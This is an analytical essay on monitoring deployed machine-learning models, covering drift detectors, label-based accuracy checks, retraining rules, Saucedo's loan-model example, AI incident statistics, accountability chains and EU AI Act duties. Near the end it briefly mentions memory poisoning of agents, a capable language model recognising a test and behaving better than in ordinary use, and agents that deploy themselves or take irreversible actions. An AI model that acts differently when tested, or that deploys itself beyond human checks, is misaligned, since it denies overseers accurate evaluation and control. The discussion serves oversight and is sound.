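Without labels, drift detectors report changes that may or may not have made the model worse, and they can miss a change that has. Seldon therefore overstates what they do when it promises, on a webinar page, detectors that "alert you to model degradation" without labels. Seldon's own researchers, Klaise and colleagues, were more careful and named the link between such alarms and model performance as one of the main open research topics.

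### Labels and estimates of accuracy

The most dependable solution is to obtain labels, even a few. If a person labelled 100 of the pixelated photographs, they would find the model right on about 37, compared with about 93 of 100 clean ones, a difference large enough to notice without refined statistics. This works when a person can tell the right answer by looking, but nobody can look at a coat and know how many the shop will sell next month. In such cases, Saucedo's metrics servers have to wait for the labels. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods in medicine, similarly finds that measuring performance directly gives the clearest information, but that the need for labels makes it better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring.

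Another approach uses old labels to estimate how much accuracy a model loses after a shift. Detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model, so *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the shift in older labelled data and measures how the model performs there.

To do this, they first have to identify the kind of change. Suppose many more coats appear at low prices. The shop may have cut its prices, or a supplier's file may have lost a digit. The price column could look the same either way, but if a digit was lost, customers still see the old prices, and the forecasts will be much less accurate. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would improve it. The method still relies on labels from before the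 shift, so it would presumably miss the effect of the rival's free returns.

### Tests designed to find harmful drift

One alternative to Saucedo's detector in Alibi Detect applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the model's ten output probabilities instead of the 32 random features. In Alibi Detect's documentation, this gave its weakest signal for extra brightness, the least harmful corruption, and very strong signals for the other three. However, it also raised an alarm when only the frequency of each class changed. It detected drift between the original training and test photographs too, perhaps because the model was more confident about photographs it had been trained on. It is therefore sensible to use reference data that the model did not see in training.

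A third detector targets harmful drift specifically. It uses an autoencoder trained so that the model gives the same answer for a reconstructed photograph as for the original. When corruption has caused the model to give a wrong answer, the two answers tend to differ, and the detector tests whether such differences have grown. Seldon's current documentation, *Kolmogorov-Smirnov data drift detector on CIFAR-10*, shows that the detector did not flag the harmless change in class frequencies and that its scores rose as more severe corruption reduced accuracy. These results are encouraging, but they concern damaged images, and the method compares the model's answers only with each other, not with the correct labels.

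*Context-aware* tests allow for changes that a team expects. A coat shop's prices and page visits differ between December and June, and an ordinary detector with a year of reference data would report drift every winter. A context-aware detector reports only the change that the season does not explain. Cobb and Van Looveren developed the version that Alibi Detect added in March 2022. It should reduce pointless alarms, but someone has to decide which changes count as context, and a change in context can itself harm a model trained on little data from that context.

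More recent research tries to tie drift alarms to actual drops in model performance. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) measure how far several predictive models disagree about new inputs. Models that agree on familiar cases often disagree where the training data gave them little guidance, which is where errors are most likely. In tests that included a large set of hospital records, the method raised few false alarms for harmless shifts. The paper presents it as a way to alert people, which seems right, since several models trained on the same outdated sales records could agree and all be wrong.

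*Sequential* tests address the problem of repeated checks. They update their evidence as data arrives and limit the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, whereas the Bonferroni correction limits it for a single batch. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to the model's expected loss, a measure of how serious its errors are. Its method raises an alarm only if the loss rises too far above its level before deployment. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes an earlier sequential method, by Amoukou and colleagues, that needs no labels because a second model estimates the first one's errors. But the second model has to learn from past errors, so a new relation between inputs and answers could make both models inaccurate.

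### What to do when a detector raises an alarm

Later evidence supports more caution about retraining than Klaise and colleagues showed in 2020, when they wrote that drift detection tells the user when to retrain a model. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes that many shifts in the data cause no significant loss of performance, and retraining after a harmless shift wastes money and may replace a good model with a worse one.

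*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a system that applies this caution. The system retrains a model only if a detector has reported drift, enough new labels are available and accuracy has fallen past a set limit. If a detector has reported drift but either of the other conditions is not met, the system alerts a person and monitors the model more closely. It can retrain later if enough labels arrive while the detector still reports drift. A fall in accuracy can also trigger an alert when no detector has reported anything.

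At the coat shop, the September price cuts would trigger an alert, and somebody could check whether the training records included enough cheap coats. The November change probably wouldn't trigger an alert until the first sales figures came in.

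## Do most AI harms arise in operation, and who should answer for them?

Saucedo does not say that most AI harms arise in operation rather than in training, either in his broad talks of 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2026 or in two articles on AI risk that he wrote while at Seldon. His emphasis on production can give that impression, but some of his own examples count against the claim.

### What Saucedo does claim

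In his 2024 talk, Saucedo said that a model starts "in a way, decaying" once it reaches production. He has repeatedly said since 2020 that a bad solution can be worse than none. A lender that uses a faulty model instead of having staff judge applications can turn away thousands of good customers before anyone notices.

He also argues that ethical principles are useless unless an organisation has the means to apply and monitor them. In the TIB recording of his 2020 keynote, he says that people can discuss discrimination all they want and agree that it is bad, but this changes nothing without the infrastructure behind it. For example, a bank may promise to treat men and women equally, but it can't tell whether it is keeping that promise if nobody records approval rates by sex.

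Most harms could still originate in development. In *Four principles for deploying AI responsibly*, Saucedo traced unethical bias to the data a model learns from before deployment. In *The top three risks posed by AI*, he gave the example of an Amazon recruitment tool that learned mainly from men's CVs and came to favour words such as "executed" and "captured". He took a similar view of security in PyCon DE's *The State of Production Machine Learning in 2023* (2023), saying that every step of the lifecycle is open to attack, starting with data preparation.

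### The loan model

In Saucedo's invented example, a loan team's model scored 99% on about 8,000 past applications and then rejected everybody. The example shows why the strong claim that most AI harms arise in operation is hard to assess.

Saucedo did not give the exact balance of approvals and rejections, but suppose 7,920 of the 8,000 applications were rejections and 80 were approvals. A model that rejects every application would be right in 99% of these cases, although it would wrongly reject all 80 people who deserved a loan. If half of the applicants in production deserve a loan, the model's accuracy there would be 50%, and all its errors would be wrongful rejections.

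The refusals happened in operation, but the model had not decayed. It was this bad from its first day. The cause was an unrepresentative sample and a measure of success that hid the problem. A drift test on the model's answers might not have raised an alert, because the model would have rejected nearly everyone in the reference data too.

In another version of the example, in NumFOCUS's *Case Study*, the records contain twice as many men as women, and the lender had approved a much smaller share of the women. The model learns to reject all women because that gives it the highest accuracy. In both versions, Saucedo's remedy starts before deployment, when the team should analyse the data with people who know the business. Before choosing a measure, the team should also ask whether a wrong approval or a wrong rejection does more damage. He also warned against simply equalising the numbers, since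 the right balance depends on what the model is for.

### Cause, appearance and prevention

A harm can be caused at one stage and appear at another, and the best chance to stop it may come at either stage. The table compares the loan model with two problems from the coat shop and a case of deliberate misuse.

| Case | Cause | Where the harm appears | First good chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
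| Loan model rejects everybody | Training data and choice of measure | Production | Before deployment, by checking the data |
| Supplier lists a €40 coat at €4 | Faulty data during production | Production | Production, before the buyers order |
| Rival offers free returns | Change in customers' behaviour during production | Production | Production, when sales figures arrive |
| Fraudster clones a voice with a working AI tool | Misuse during production, perhaps helped by weak safeguards | Production | Before release, by adding safeguards |

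All four harms appear in production. But if the strong claim is only about where harms appear, it is nearly true by definition, because a model seldom hurts anyone until somebody uses it. Some harms do occur earlier, such as when a developer violates people's privacy while collecting training data.

The causal version of the claim is more interesting but much harder to support. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) identifies seven possible sources of harm from machine learning, spread across data collection, development and deployment. It helps people look for causes at each stage, but it does not measure how common each source is.

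### What the incident figures count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near misses involving AI, has the figures that seem to support the strong claim most clearly. Its page on incident timing covers 988 incidents.

| Timing | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Post-deployment | 958 | 97% |
| Pre-deployment | 22 | 2% |
| Other | 8 | 1% |

The categories come from researchers at MIT, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that only 2% of incidents were pre-deployment. However, the database defines timing as the stage at which a risk "is presented as occurring". A news report about the loan model would describe refused customers, so the incident would probably count as post-deployment even though the fault was in the training data.

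This seems to happen often, judging by other counts on the same page. The database has 253 incidents under "lack of capability or robustness" and 115 under unfair discrimination. Some of these 368 incidents surely began with poor data or design, but only 30 incidents in the whole database are outside the post-deployment group, so at least 338 of the 368 must be in it.

Descriptions of the timing label also vary. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes it as the stage that the harm "stems from", which seems to refer to the harm's cause. Under that description, the loan model would belong in the pre-deployment group.

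A language model assigns the labels, and the update tested several such models against two human experts on ten incidents. On the group of categories that includes timing, every model agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. This is weak evidence about timing, because when almost every incident is post-deployment, a model can agree with the experts nearly every time by always choosing that label.

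Which incidents the database includes matters even more. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the database tracks "realized harm from AI deployment". If a developer finds a dangerous fault in testing and withholds the model, there is usually no harm to report. The count therefore leaves out most problems that people solve before release, and it depends on what volunteers choose to submit.

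MIT's AI Risk Repository, a separate project, collects risks from published documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks and also sorts them by timing. The overview defines the timing groups but doesn't give the share of risks in each. Even a large post-deployment share would show only how often authors write about such risks. If ten frameworks list biased hiring and one lists a faulty medical device, biased hiring is not necessarily ten times as common.

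Sorting incidents by how they happened is more useful for finding causes. CSET's *Key Takeaways* lists six mechanisms of harm, including harm by design, misuse, cyberattacks and AI failures. Harm by design begins before release, misuse begins after it, and an AI failure could start at either stage. The list does not show what share of harm begins at each stage.

Many harms in the incident data come from people who misuse AI. The database lists 283 incidents, or 29%, under malicious actors and misuse, including 193 cases of fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These harms fit the strong claim better than the loan model does, but Saucedo's drift detectors would do little about them, because a fraudster's voice-cloning tool, for example, may be working exactly as its developers intended.

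### Who is responsible?

In his article on the three risks, Saucedo asks who should answer when a self-driving car hits somebody. It could be the designer of the algorithm that recognises people, the developer who deployed it, the compliance officer who approved it or the legislator who allowed the car on the road. He recommends settling this before the technology goes into use, with a "chain of accountability" that holds everyone involved responsible.

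His talks divide the work between three levels:

- Practitioners should be competent in their field, choose suitable tools and follow good technical practice.
- Teams should combine different skills and bring in experts on the subject at the right points, such as an underwriter for a loan model.
- Organisations should set objectives, decide who can approve what, and give staff a way to escalate problems.

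Saucedo insists that large ethical questions should not fall on a single developer. He said in 2023 that a group of responsible people can still produce an irresponsible result, because nobody checks what happens where one person's work meets another's. In the NumFOCUS case study, he adds that clear accountability protects a junior data scientist from unfair blame for an accident.

This is sensible, but when everyone in the chain is responsible for everything, nobody may have a particular duty. The lender in Saucedo's example would need to assign specific duties. It could make the data scientist responsible for comparing the sample with recent applications, the head underwriter for approving the measure of success, and one named manager for deciding to go live. That manager would also need the authority to switch the model off.

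Saucedo also wants people outside the data science team to be able to detect bias. He argues that those closest to the users will notice changes in the data sooner. The lender's call-centre staff might realise within a day that the model was rejecting everyone, but this would help only if they knew whom to tell and that person was required to respond.

### Eight principles and a checklist

The Institute turned its general aims into eight commitments for practitioners. Sharing4Good's *The 8 machine learning principles* reproduces them:

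1. *Human augmentation*: assess the effect of wrong predictions and, when reasonable, have people review them.
2. *Bias evaluation*: understand, document and monitor bias in development and production.
3. *Explainability by justification*: make systems more transparent where reasonable.
4. *Reproducible operations*: build what is needed to reproduce results to a reasonable level.
5. *Displacement strategy*: record information that helps reduce the impact on workers whose jobs are automated.
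6. *Practical accuracy*: use measures of accuracy and cost that suit the task.
7. *Trust by privacy*: protect the data of people whom the system affects.
8. *Data risk awareness*: take reasonable steps to secure data and models during development.

The second and sixth principles apply directly to the loan model. A team that followed them would have looked at rejection rates and questioned the 99%. But the principles are hard to enforce, because four of the eight depend on what is "reasonable". Only the second mentions production, and none mentions drift. Each also begins with "I commit", which makes it a personal promise, although Saucedo wants teams and organisations to share the burden.

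The Institute's procurement framework is more practical. It gives a buyer questions to ask a supplier, much like a security questionnaire, such as whether the supplier can track versions of a model, whether it can use measures other than accuracy, and whether it monitors its models. Saucedo said in the keynote that experts found it hard to agree on best practice but much easier to agree on warning signs, so the Institute built the checklist around those.

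He would accept a supplier's commitment to add some of the missing capabilities later. This makes the checklist usable for small suppliers, but a buyer should also ask for evidence. A supplier may be able to measure rejection rates by sex without ever having done so for the model on sale. Asking for last month's figures would show whether it has.

### Human review in proportion to risk

Saucedo thinks the amount of checking should depend on how much damage a mistake could do. He contrasts a model that recommends meal plans to professional athletes with one that approves bank loans, where the case for human review is stronger. In the keynote, he made the same comparison between a prototype and software for railway signals. Some projects may need approval from an ethics board, while a quick experiment may need very little checking. If the necessary checks cost more than a project is worth,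 he accepts that the organisation should not use AI for it.

Under the loan rule in the NumFOCUS case study, the model handles applications for which its confidence is at least 80%, and a person handles the rest. If 700 of 1,000 applications pass the threshold, the lender's staff have to review only 300.

This rule works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The faulty loan model learned mostly from rejections, so it would probably reject people with high confidence. Few applications would reach a person, and the model would make its worst mistakes without review.

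Reviewing a random sample of the model's rejections would also help. If half of the applicants deserved loans, an underwriter who reviewed 50 rejections would find about 25 mistakes. The lender could do this before launch by running the model on new applications while staff still made the decisions, so that the model's errors would harm nobody.

### The AI inventory and European law

An organisation can't assign owners or reviews to models it has forgotten. Saucedo therefore recommends an *AI inventory*, a record of every AI application in use. He said in 2023 that it should help an organisation find its models, assess the risk of each and decide where to focus its efforts.

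Keeping an inventory is hard because, as Saucedo pointed out in 2024, a team can deploy the same trained model in several places or combine it with models from other projects. The coat shop might use its forecasting model both to order stock and to set discounts. These uses need separate entries, since a forecast that is accurate enough for setting a discount may be too inaccurate for a large order. Each entry should name the person responsible, the model version in use, the data the model depends on and the monitors attached to it.

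At PyCon DE in 2026, Saucedo cited the inventory as an example of the governance that organisations are introducing as the EU regulates AI. The AI Act contains no general duty to keep an inventory, but an organisation would struggle to comply without knowing which of its systems the Act covers.

The Act's main duties after deployment concern high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider of a high-risk system must monitor its performance throughout its life and report serious incidents to the authorities. An organisation that uses the system must also monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The lender would have these duties, but the coat shop's forecasts would not normally count as high-risk.

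Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

### Do language models need a different process?

After his 2024 talk, somebody asked Saucedo how the process for language models differs from the one for traditional machine learning. He answered that "there should be no difference". He meant that an organisation should have one process for assessing, approving and running its models, and extend it for risky uses. He compared language models with large search systems, which also combine many components that need separate monitoring.

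By 2026, Saucedo was describing a separate set of tools for language models and agents, including guardrails, which block unwanted inputs or outputs, and software that coordinates several agents. He had also worked with OWASP, a software security organisation, on a list of threats such as *memory poisoning*, in which an attacker plants false information that an agent stores and uses later. The new tools are compatible with his earlier answer, because an organisation can use them within the same approval process. He expects the two sets of tools to start converging by 2033.

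A talk abstract by another speaker at PyCon DE & PyData (2026) partly supports Saucedo with the example of an agent that sends customer support tickets to the right department. It works well at first, but its decisions slowly get worse as products and terminology change, while the dashboards stay green. The speaker argues that such failures are harder to detect because language models' errors can seem plausible. But the basic problem is familiar, since the coat model's November forecasts were also plausible and wrong.

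The checks still have to change. The shop can compare a sales forecast with one number, but a written reply to a customer may have many acceptable versions, so someone has to judge its quality. An agent may also issue refunds or delete records. Saucedo's 2020 design sends warnings after the model has answered, which is too late to stop an irreversible action. Such an agent needs limits on what it can do and approval before serious actions.

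Testing is also less dependable because a capable language model, unlike a forecasting model, may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Good results before release therefore give less assurance about production. Saucedo's answer still applies to the approval process, but reusing the same tests and monitors for language models would be a mistake.

### AI that deploys itself

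At PyCon DE, an audience member asked what would happen if AI became autonomous enough to deploy itself. Saucedo answered from a "non-existential perspective". He found it hard to imagine a system like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, repairing itself when about half of organisations did not monitor their models. He expects automation to let scientists and other experts work at a higher level, and thinks the better question is what they could build at that level.

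The lack of monitoring is a poor reason for reassurance, because an organisation can let an agent deploy software without any means of checking what it does, and the agent's mistakes would then be harder to notice. A survey of ordinary organisations is also weak evidence of what the most advanced AI developers can automate. Saucedo himself forecasts self-repairing systems by 2033, which raises the question of who controls them.

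Some automatic repairs are fairly safe. The coat shop could let software restore last month's model if the new one starts failing, because the staff know how the old model behaves and can reverse the change. It would be riskier to let an agent train a replacement, choose the test, decide that it has passed and deploy it, because a fault in the agent's judgement could affect every step. The shop would need a person to set the test independently and be able to stop the deployment.
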